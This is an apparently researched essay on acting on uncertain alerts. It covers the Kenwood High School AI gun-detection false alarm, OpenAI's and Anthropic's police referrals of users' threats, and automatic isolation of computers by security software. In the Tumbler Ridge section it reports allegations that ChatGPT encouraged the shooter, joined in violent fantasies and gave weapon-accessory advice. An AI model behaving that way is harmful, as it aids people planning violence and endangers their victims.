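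The principal told investigators that the alert came as a text message with a link to a video. The principal watched the video, paused it and enlarged the student's hand. The Inspector General found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the separate cancellation message. The principal reported trying to reach the safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds. The complaint alleges instead that the principal did not try to find out whether the alert was still active. In either account, the principal could act on the old image without first seeing that trained staff had rejected it.

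When the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's officer, it became a second report outside Omnilert's system, and canceling the original alert could not withdraw it. By the time this report reached patrol officers, it described a suspicious person with a weapon. The district's account does not mention anyone telling them that it came from an AI alert that reviewers had canceled 11 minutes earlier. Officials in the ship episode had the same trouble with an AI claim that looked like an ordinary intelligence report, but at Kenwood the correction existed before anyone asked for armed help.

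### A 90% probability

The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group that represents the students, says the alert gave a 90% probability that there was a gun on campus. If the principal saw that number, calling the school's officer was understandable. But the number could simply mean that the shape in the image strongly resembled the guns Omnilert used to train its software. The 90% would be calibrated only if about nine in ten such alerts involved a gun.

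The Inspector General's figures suggest that the alerts deserved much less confidence. Omnilert's review removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both rates applied to the same 10,000 flags, 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

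In their lawsuit, the students treat the second figure as a false positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects worth a closer look. The software may be working correctly when it flags a replica. But for someone deciding whether to send armed officers, the share of alerts that need them matters more than the share that contain something gun-shaped.

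Canceling the alert should have lowered confidence even for someone who believed it had a 90% chance of showing a gun. Suppose trained reviewers wrongly clear 5% of real guns and correctly clear 95% of harmless objects. After they cancel an alert, a 90% chance of a gun falls to 32%, which is still substantial. If the chance began at 1%, close to the upper limit suggested by the district's record, it falls to about 1 in 1,900. The right response after a cancellation therefore depends on whether the original probability was calibrated, which the principal could not know from one alert.

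The bag may not have been the only cause of the alert. The Inspector General attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and to an object extending slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. Omnilert also blamed the lighting. Finding the cause may help the company improve its detector, but people can hold a phone, a flute or an umbrella in much the same way.

The Inspector General found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks for objects and doesn't consider race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part, and asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates had been white. The software's design doesn't settle that question, which is about the principal, or prove that the detector works equally well on everyone. A program that ignores race can still make more mistakes with darker hands or in poor light,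 and testing for this would require comparing its error rates across many images.

### Whether human review worked

Omnilert and the district initially said the system had worked as intended. After the students sued in November 2026, the company apologized but defended its approach. It told WCBM (*Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips*, 2026) that it sends anything that might be a gun to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It added that district staff had canceled the alert in about two minutes and that everyone who received it had been notified.

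The reviewers did identify the mistake, and an oversensitive detector is reasonable when a false alarm takes only a minute of a reviewer's time. But a false alarm can do more harm if people who see the unreviewed alert can start a severe response. Omnilert sent the alert to 15 people just as the designated staff began their review. If each recipient mistakenly acted on one in 10,000 canceled alerts, 3,000 such alerts would lead to four or five needless calls to the police. Even well-trained recipients will occasionally make a mistake, so sending the alert to fewer people reduces the risk.

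The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Switching to the app is the most promising change if the app keeps the cancellation visible beside the image, because that removes one cause of the mistake. The district had promised mainly reminders and retraining. Training can help, but a principal may go a year without needing it and then have to remember it while looking at what appears to be a gun. Investigators could not confirm how much training took place before the incident because the district produced no attendance logs.

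A sensitive system can also miss a real attack. In May 2026 a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system there. The suit alleges that the software was running but did not detect the attacker's handgun before the shooting, which killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, and that Omnilert failed to disclose limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of a weapon is visible. No court has established these claims. If the gun was out of the cameras' view, a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms without preventing the miss.

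In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, Eberhart (2026) describes the Kenwood case as a test of the companies' promises and of their legal responsibility when an alert is wrong. The outcome could affect where the companies set their alert thresholds. A company that might pay damages for missed guns but never for false alarms has a reason to flag almost everything, even if the false alarms harm schools and students. Liability for both mistakes would bring the company's incentives closer to the threshold formula, although juries may not weigh the two mistakes as a school would.

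Baltimore County had another false alarm in 2025, when an AI alert about a possible gun led Parkville High School to relocate students. Police found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). That December, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a different company's system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun and the company's reviewers forwarded the alert. A lockdown can frighten hundreds of children, but staff can end it with an announcement, and no officer has to point a gun at anyone.

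### What police may do on weak evidence

American law already ties what police may do to the strength of their evidence. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), officers may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a crime. To pat the person down for weapons, they also need reason to suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, which is stronger evidence that the person has committed a crime. Officers may draw guns or use handcuffs during a stop when they reasonably fear for their safety, but a stop that resembles an arrest may require probable cause.

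The Supreme Court has refused to assign exact percentages to reasonable suspicion and probable cause. Federal judges surveyed by the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff around 1980 put them at about 30% and 45% on average. By that rough guide, officers who knew only that a burglar alarm had sounded, or that Omnilert had forwarded an alert, would have too little evidence to stop a person nearby. They could still go and look, and an officer who then saw someone climbing out of a broken window would have enough new evidence to stop that person.

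*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) applies this reasoning to a report of a gun. An anonymous caller told Miami police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young Black men there, one in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun and nothing suspicious, but they searched the man in the plaid shirt and found a gun. The Court ruled unanimously that the search was illegal. The caller's correct description of the shirt helped officers find the right person, but gave them no reason to trust the claim about the gun. Finding the gun did not make the search legal, because officers have to justify a search by what they know before it.

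Florida had argued that guns are dangerous enough to justify an exception. The Court refused because anyone could then have another person searched by phoning in a false report. It left open whether a greater danger, such as a bomb, might allow a search on weaker evidence, which would fit the threshold formula. It also left open whether officials in schools and airports might have more freedom to search. A court could use that point to distinguish a school from a bus stop, but letting school staff search a bag is a much smaller step than letting police surround students at gunpoint.

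A camera alert also differs from an anonymous call because officers can look at the picture. A clear image of a rifle would be strong evidence, whatever the software's past record, while a blurred object in a student's hand adds little to the software's guess. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency call about a dangerous driver was enough to justify a stop, partly because the caller claimed to have just seen the event. Courts would have to decide how far an image, or a tip from an AI company or AI agent, can be trusted on similar grounds. In a 2020 case about a gunshot sensor, a federal appeals court upheld a stop that also rested on emergency calls and a car leaving the scene, but doubted that the alert alone would have been enough.

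Officers often act on messages from colleagues and can't investigate each one from the beginning. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop someone based on another department's notice if the issuing department had reasonable suspicion. Passing a claim along does not improve the evidence for it. This was a problem at Kenwood, where patrol officers had a report of an armed person even though a police department liaison had already judged that there was no gun. The officers may have acted in good faith, but the report was based on an image that their own department had helped to reject.

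The law also requires suspicion about each person. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected the search of a customer who was in a bar that police had a warrant to search. The alert at Kenwood concerned an object in one student's hand, but officers allegedly handcuffed and searched all four students. Officers who fear a gun have reason to keep a group under control, but standing beside Allen was little evidence that the other three were armed.

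### The cost of waiting in a real shooting

One argument for a fast armed response is that mass shootings happen quickly. In an FBI study of active shooter incidents from 2000 to 2013, 44 of the 63 incidents whose duration could be determined ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two. Most incidents in the full study ended before police arrived. If a camera detects a gun before the first shot, spending two minutes reviewing the alert could use up most of the warning time.

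Officers waited 77 minutes to confront the gunman in the 2022 shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the best-known example of deadly delay. He killed 19 children and two teachers. The officers had heard gunfire and faced an active attack, so their failure is a strong argument against waiting when the evidence is overwhelming. It gives less guidance on how to respond to a camera image that might show a gun or only a bag of chips.

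For an ambiguous image, the choice between reviewing an alert first and sending officers immediately is closer than either side tends to admit. Suppose that one in 1,000 forwarded alerts shows someone about to start shooting, and that a two-minute review would then lead to one more death. Skipping the review would save one life per 1,000 alerts and send officers with drawn guns to 999 other scenes. Counting deaths alone, that would be worthwhile if fewer than one in 999 of those encounters killed someone. This is plausible, so the fact that most alerts are false isn't enough to rule out an immediate response. But the calculation leaves out the fear and lasting trauma of the other encounters, which put Allen in therapy a month later and are certain to be far more common than deaths.

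Officers can set out while the image is being reviewed. At Kenwood the review took at most two minutes, and the first officer arrived about six minutes after the principal's report. If a car had set out at 7:04 and taken as long to get there, the staff could have canceled the trip before it arrived, and the review would not have delayed the response to a real attack. American bomber crews started their engines during missile alerts for the same reason.

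Dispatching a car for every alert would repeat the problem with gunshot sensors. The district received thousands of alerts in about two years, so police would send cars several times a day, leaving some unavailable for other emergencies. A school could reserve early dispatch for images that its reviewers cannot clear within a minute. It would also need a reliable way to recall officers, because a lost cancellation is more dangerous when they are already on their way.

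### Between no response and drawn guns

Schools and police have many options between ignoring an alert and confronting a student at gunpoint. They could match their response to the evidence roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Response | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags an object | A trained reviewer examines the video | Close the alert |
| The reviewer cannot rule out a gun | School staff check live cameras and call an adult nearby, and a patrol car may start toward the school | Recall the car |
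| Two reviewers think a gun is likely, with no sign of an attack | Officers approach with the video, keep their distance if they can, and move other people away | Explain the mistake and leave |
| Someone hears shots, or sees a person threatening others with a gun | Officers enter at once to stop the attack | Partly irreversible |
| Reviewers cancel the alert, and nobody has new evidence | Nobody sends officers, and dispatchers recall any already on the way | Reopen the alert if new evidence appears |

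Officers who receive the image, rather than just a radio message about a person with a weapon, can judge the evidence for themselves and recognize the right person, but the image can also mislead them. According to the complaint, police at Kenwood received a screenshot, and it triggered the armed response. A still image can show the misleading moment and leave out what happened next. If it arrives with the word "gun", automation bias may also lead officers to see one, especially on a phone in a moving car.

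Officers therefore need the video, the reviewers' conclusion and the alert's current status along with the image. New footage would be even more useful. The first officer arrived nineteen minutes after the alert, and later video from the same cameras might have shown Allen eating from the bag or putting it in his pocket. Calling the coach who gave him the chips would have been a more independent check.

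The students want a court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told when a call started with AI. Any of these measures might have stopped the response at Kenwood. Officers who have come to distrust "stupid AI cameras" may respond too slowly to a correct alert if they know it came from AI, but hiding the source would leave them unable to judge the evidence.

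The group also proposes requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule could be dangerous if it applied to every call, since reviewers looking at one camera may clear a real gun that a teacher can see. It works better if it covers only evidence the reviewers have already examined. A principal who has only the canceled image would have to ask them to look again, while one who hears a shot should call the police immediately.

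## When AI companies report users' threats to the police

Police at Kenwood High School acted on an alert that trained reviewers had already rejected. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, faces the opposite complaint. In June 2025 its staff reviewed an alert about a user who described gun violence, and the company banned the user without telling the police. About eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

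### From the flag to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so the company closed the account but did not report the user.

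The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some wanted to alert the police. According to the policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, the software flagged the user's conversations several times that month. OpenAI's staff examined the alert and judged that it fell short of the threshold.

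The attack took place on February 10, 2026. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that the 18-year-old shooter killed eight people and wounded several others. The shooter's mother and half-brother were killed at home, and the others at the local secondary school. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account and gave it to the police.

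Journalists have since published parts of the chats. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot telling the user, "You can still be twisted." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman was still waiting for OpenAI's answers in September. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT encouraged the shooter as well as producing a warning. It is unclear which of these chats the reviewers had read in June 2025, so outsiders can't yet judge how good the reviewers' decision was given the evidence they had.

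OpenAI did not know that police officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to the owner. Suppose that the chats alone justified 1% confidence in an attack, and that such a history is 20 times as common among real attackers as among other flagged users. The history would then raise confidence to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but nobody could combine the evidence unless OpenAI made a report. A report might still have led to only one conversation on a doorstep.

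### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how an alert can now reach the police.

| Step | Who acts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software scans chats and user behavior for signs of harm | A flag |
| Review | Trained staff read the flagged chat in context, including past behavior | Dismissal, a ban or a closer investigation |
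| Investigation | Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases | A decision on whether to refer |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Police decide what to do |

OpenAI's standard for referring users to the police has barely changed, but less specific evidence can now meet it. In 2025 OpenAI reserved referrals for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Reviewers may now find an imminent and credible risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account under these criteria.

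That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent". A reviewer who knew in June 2025 exactly when the attack would happen would have had to conclude that it was not imminent. Either OpenAI now interprets the word loosely, or the chats looked more urgent than the eventual delay suggests. A clearer rule would base the decision to report on how likely and how serious the harm is, and use urgency to decide how quickly to report it.

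O'Leary dated the change to "several months" before the letter, which suggests that OpenAI made it after the ban but before the shooting. If so, the company had a rule that covered the account while there was still time to act, but did not apply it to the account, which it had already closed. A company that lowers its threshold could review the borderline cases it decided not to report under the old one. These would be far fewer than new flags, because reviewers have already dismissed the obvious mistakes.

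### What review must achieve at this scale

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A detector that wrongly flags one user in 1,000 each week would produce 1.2 million false flags a week. This rate is plausible for a sensitive detector, because OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had chats with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and many other people write crime fiction or vent about a former boss. Reviewing the false flags at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, a week's work for 2,500 full-time reviewers. Strangers would also read the private chats of 1.2 million harmless people.

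Nobody knows how many users are planning serious violence. Suppose there are 100 in a given week, and the detector and the reviewers together recognize 80 of them. The table shows how accurate the reviewers must be about everyone else.

| Share of police reports that are real | False reports per week | Harmless flags that reviewers may wrongly pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 20% | 320 | 1 in 3,750 |
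| 5% | 1,520 | 1 in 790 |
| 1% | 7,920 | 1 in 150 |

A single review that passed on 2% of harmless flags to the police would be far too weak. Police would receive 24,000 reports a week about harmless people, and only one report in 300 would involve a real threat.

Further rounds of review help only up to a point, because every reviewer reads the same chat, and a convincing joke or first-person story may fool them all. If three reviewers in turn each forwarded 2% of the harmless flags they saw, and their errors were independent, only about 10 false reports a week would be left. But if one false flag in 1,000 fools every reviewer, 1,200 a week will survive any number of reviews, and at best about 6% of the reports will be real. To do better, someone needs evidence from outside the chat, such as whether the person has a gun or has threatened a classmate. Families, schools and police may have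 that evidence, but an AI company usually doesn't.

A precision of 6% may be enough for some kinds of response. By the threshold formula, if reporting a real attacker prevents 19 times as much harm as a needless report causes, a report is worth making when confidence is above 5%. Burglar alarms are about as precise, but they send officers to a building, while these reports would send them to a named person.

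OpenAI's actual referrals are far below any of these numbers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Two hundred in a quarter is about 15 a week, or one for every 78 million weekly users. If 100 users a week were planning violence, 15 referrals would miss at least 85 of them, but if only five were planning it, at least 10 of the 15 referrals would be wrong. The threshold could therefore be much too high or somewhat too low, and telling which would require knowing the outcomes of the referrals.

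### The argument for reporting sooner

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's executives two weeks after the shooting. Solomon was disappointed that the company offered no substantial new safety measures, and Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened to regulate it if it did not change. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

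By late April, families of people shot in the attack had filed a series of lawsuits against OpenAI over its failure to report the shooter's account (Harrison Dupré, *Too Little, Too Late*). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company failed to warn the police and then did not deliver the reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, says OpenAI has refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

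The case for a lower threshold is strongest if a report is a request for police to check the threat. An officer can look up past calls and speak to a parent before deciding on anything severe. OpenAI's staff could do neither, so requiring them to be nearly certain before reporting would keep the alert from the people best able to check it.

Medicine has an older precedent. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist working for a defense lawyer to disclose a client's plans despite legal privilege. It considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the likely harm was death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. A threat could count as imminent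 even if the attack might be years away, as long as the threat created a sense of urgency. That reading of imminence would make it easier to explain why OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers have only text, which may come from someone who is pretending.

### What a mistaken report can do

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes wider reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he writes that low standards could expose harmless users to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that a duty to report could be limited to chatbots, since email and cloud storage companies hold just as much private writing. He thinks a report would have been better than a ban in hindsight, but that it is fairer to judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed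 it. He would start by making companies publish their standards and yearly totals of what they disclose to police.

A case that Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times in 2022 shows that a company can report an innocent user even after human review. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, photos and location history. The investigator concluded that there had been no crime, but couldn't reach the father because Google had cut off his email and phone number. Google refused to restore the account even after he was cleared.

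The police check worked in that case, and much of the lasting damage came from the ban. The detector had to classify a new photograph, which is harder than recognizing a known image. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that 12,614 of the company's 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 came from matching uploads against known abuse material. Written threats can't be matched against a database like that, so reviewers have to work out what each one means, as Google's reviewers had to with the photograph.

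A police visit can do far more harm than an investigation on paper. In June 2020, someone worried about Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman in Edmundston, New Brunswick, asked the police for a wellness check. The officer who went shot and killed her. He said she had come toward him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him.

Such deaths are rare. American police kill about 1,000 people a year in roughly 50 million encounters, or one person per 50,000 encounters. At that rate, the 1,520 needless reports a week in the 5% row would lead to one or two deaths a year if each one produced a visit. Visits to suspected gunmen are more dangerous than average, but even at ten times the risk, police would have to prevent only about 16 deaths a year to offset the deaths from these visits. Counting only deaths therefore favors reporting, so the case against it depends on smaller but much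 more common harms.

A report to the police leaves a record that can harm the user later. In 2014 Ontario's privacy commissioner found that police were entering suicide attempts in a database that American border officers could read, and that some Canadians had been turned away at the border because of their mental health history. OpenAI can reverse a ban on appeal, but it can't make the police delete a report. The risk is greater in countries where police persecute dissidents, and OpenAI has not said which countries received its referrals.

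Reporting may also discourage people from describing violent thoughts. Some would lose a chance to be talked out of violence, and the most determined could move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees the chat. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason for caution.

One of the two cases OpenAI cites as successes is also disputed. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held the man for 54 days. His lawyer denies guilt and says OpenAI handed over what the man typed but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had suggested or encouraged any of it. The reports about the Tumbler Ridge chats suggest that a chatbot's replies can matter in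 such cases.

### Other companies and the law

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from August and September 2026. In one, a user claimed on a Friday afternoon to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. The company told San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. A delay of more than three days is hard to defend if the threat was imminent.

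The other user, a woman in Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic alerted the authorities. She said she used Claude as a diary (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). Deputies arrested her on a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. She had named a target and a weapon, so her messages came closer to meeting OpenAI's older criteria than the Tumbler Ridge chats apparently did. But a threat typed to a chatbot is weaker evidence of intent than one sent to the victim.

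Brinsa mainly criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the threshold it used or saying what happens to chats that fall below it. Google's and Meta's policies are similarly general. Google may contact authorities if it reasonably believes it can prevent death or serious physical harm, and Meta works with police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Neither policy gives a probability or explains how staff assess one.

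OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but has no count of referrals about threats. Anthropic's page has none either, although it does show how often the company reversed its own bans. Users appealed 398,000 bans in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 of them, or about 11%. Most of the bans probably had nothing to do with violence, but the figure shows how many mistakes can come to light when people can contest a decision, which the subject of a secret police report can't do.

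American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. It allows but does not require them to report threats when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law has a similar emergency exception. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled how far this duty covers private conversations with a chatbot, because it applies to hosting and a chatbot does more than store what users type.

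Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would regulate chatbots. Operators would have to take "emergency measures in crisis situations" and publish safety plans, according to the government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The summary mentions no general duty to call the police. Companies would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to dig.watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, which is close to what Geist had asked for. But in *Everything All At Once* (2026), Geist called the bill a risky "Trust Us" bet, partly because of the power it would give a new regulator. Sharma wants more, and has asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

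If a company publishes its threshold, users can learn to stay below it. The company could avoid most of this problem by publishing the general standard, the number of referrals and the share that police found to be justified, while keeping the detector's exact triggers secret. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including any of these figures.

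### Between a ban and a police report

A ban is a weak response to someone who may be dangerous. It is meant to stop the chatbot from helping, but it does nothing about the person's plans, and the company can no longer see what they write. The person may also keep chatting through a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. OpenAI and other companies have several other options and already use some of them.

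| Step | Harm if the alert is false | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give more cautious answers and suggest a crisis line | A novelist gets a less useful reply | The user can ignore it |
| End the chat | A brief interruption | The user can start again elsewhere |
| Alert a parent or trusted contact | Lost privacy, perhaps a family quarrel | Someone must have set it up in advance |
| Have a trained counselor contact the user | An awkward or intrusive conversation | The user may lie or refuse |
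| Ask for a welfare check | A frightening visit and possibly a record | Police often carry it out |

ChatGPT already suggests local crisis services, and OpenAI plans to add the first two steps for violence more widely. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more careful with information someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs, and that it will be able to end chats that fixate on hurting someone. These steps do so little harm that they make sense at very low confidence, even for most of the 1.2 million false flags.

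OpenAI introduced parental controls in fall 2025, after it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Adults can now also name a trusted contact. Both features are mainly for users who may harm themselves, and someone planning an attack has little reason to sign up. The person alerted could also be in danger. The shooter's mother was among the first victims at Tumbler Ridge. A company would need to consider whom the user is angry with before alerting anyone at home.

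A person at risk of harming others may also be at risk of self-harm. Many people who carry out mass shootings, for example, are suicidal beforehand, so reviewing the two risks separately may mean that each review misses some of the warning signs. Reviewers who assess a threat should also see any self-harm flags on the same account.

A trained person who talks with the user could learn things that aren't in the chat. A counselor might ask whether the user has a weapon, whom they are angry with and whether anyone else knows. A novelist could quickly explain the plot. Someone in trouble might accept help, and a refusal combined with other warning signs would be a reason for a stronger response. Contacting 1.2 million people a week would be impossible, but a company could contact the few thousand whom reviewers can't clear. It should not contact the user when an attack may be close, because the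 message could tip off the attacker.

Schools already investigate threats before deciding how to respond. Dewey Cornell and colleagues tested a threat-assessment procedure in 35 Virginia schools, where staff interviewed the student who made the threat and witnesses. Staff found that about 70% of 188 threats were jokes, flashes of anger or similar outbursts, which they could resolve quickly. The other 30% needed protective measures. Schools in British Columbia also have threat-assessment teams, which can combine what teachers, police and health workers know. An AI company could send a worrying but less urgent case to such a team if the law allowed it and the team could receive the full chat, including the chatbot's replies.

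A welfare check is the last step before treating someone as a suspect. It suits cases where the person seems unwell and may have a weapon but has described no definite plan. Police carry out these checks in many places, so the user may see little difference from a criminal investigation, and Moore's death shows that a check can turn deadly. Some cities send mental health workers instead of an officer or alongside one, but a remote town of about 2,400 people like Tumbler Ridge may have no such team. The company can still influence the response by telling the dispatcher exactly what the user wrote, what nobody has confirmed, and that it is requesting a welfare check rather than reporting an attack in progress.

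## Automatic isolation of computers suspected of being hacked

A security team that cuts a laptop off the office network can usually reconnect it in minutes, whereas an AI company can't take back a report to the police. Letting software act on an unconfirmed alert is therefore fairly low-risk on a computer network. Security teams are also under strong pressure to automate this response, because their analysts receive far more alerts than they can read, most of them false. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, collected 15,060 alerts from a single monitoring program at one company in a week.

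### From a log entry to a wiped disk

Security teams can automate a range of responses, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Action | Effect on an intruder | Harm if the alert is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | None | None | Nothing to undo |
| Ask for a second login factor, such as a code from a phone | Stops someone who has only the password | A few seconds' delay | Enter the code |
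| Suspend the session | Forces the intruder to log in again | Perhaps some unsaved work | Log in again |
| Isolate the machine | Ends remote control of it and stops attacks spreading from it | One person can't work, or a service stops | Reconnect it |
| Disable the account | Blocks every device and service that relies on it | The person loses access to everything | An administrator restores it |
| Wipe or rebuild the machine | Removes the intruder's software | Hours of work, lost data and lost evidence | Restore what the backups hold |

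How severe isolation is compared with other responses depends on the target. Isolating a receptionist's laptop is milder than disabling the finance director's account, but isolating the server that takes customers' payments could be worse than either. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), points out that cutting a machine's power instead destroys the contents of its memory, which investigators may need. An isolated machine keeps running and stays connected to the security software, so analysts can examine it and release it remotely.

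Commercial products already take some of these steps without human approval. Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack on a customer using its Defender software. On the first day, the intruder mapped the network and tried to guess passwords, and Defender raised alerts. On the second day, the intruder obtained several powerful accounts and began moving between machines. Defender then acted automatically against five compromised accounts, blocking thousands of login attempts.

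### How quickly intruders spread

The main argument for automatic action is that people respond too slowly. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first computer they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which means defenders had about 40% less time. In another case, according to it-daily's *CrowdStrike*, an intruder began copying data out of the network four minutes after getting in.

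Microsoft gives a timeline of one automatic isolation, at the direct-selling company QNET. Two of Defender's detection engines raised an alert in the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to determine that the machine should be isolated and another 26 to isolate it. This cut off the intruder's program before it could download more software, and no analyst had to do anything in those 128 seconds. However, the user had opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the alert came at 09:23. The intruder may therefore have had access to the machine for up to 53 minutes before the alert, a delay that automatic response cannot shorten because it begins only after detection.

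Microsoft and CrowdStrike both sell automatic defenses, and vendors are likely to choose case studies that went well. The speed figures are still strong evidence against leaving every alert in a queue, but they don't measure how often the software would isolate the wrong machine or how many attacks it would miss.

### A simulated test of automatic containment

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured these trade-offs in a simulated company with 200 employees, modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Over a day and a half, the simulator mixed 73 attacks with innocent activity that resembled them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detection software combined weak signals about each person or machine and raised 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the attacks. The other 34 raised no alert, so no response could have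 contained them.

A language model received each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's job and usual working hours. It labeled the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence level. Canale used these verdicts to simulate three response policies. In one, a person reviewed every alert. In the other two, a "malicious" verdict at or above a set confidence immediately isolated the suspected computer, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person.

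| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 0.8 confidence | Automatic at 0.95 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 | Not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | Not reported |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 | Not reported |
| Automatic actions per day | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful actions per day | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Wrongful share | None | 12.5% | 9.3% |

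Automation was about three times as fast and needed far less work from analysts, but it contained only about half as many attacks, and one in eight of its actions affected someone innocent.

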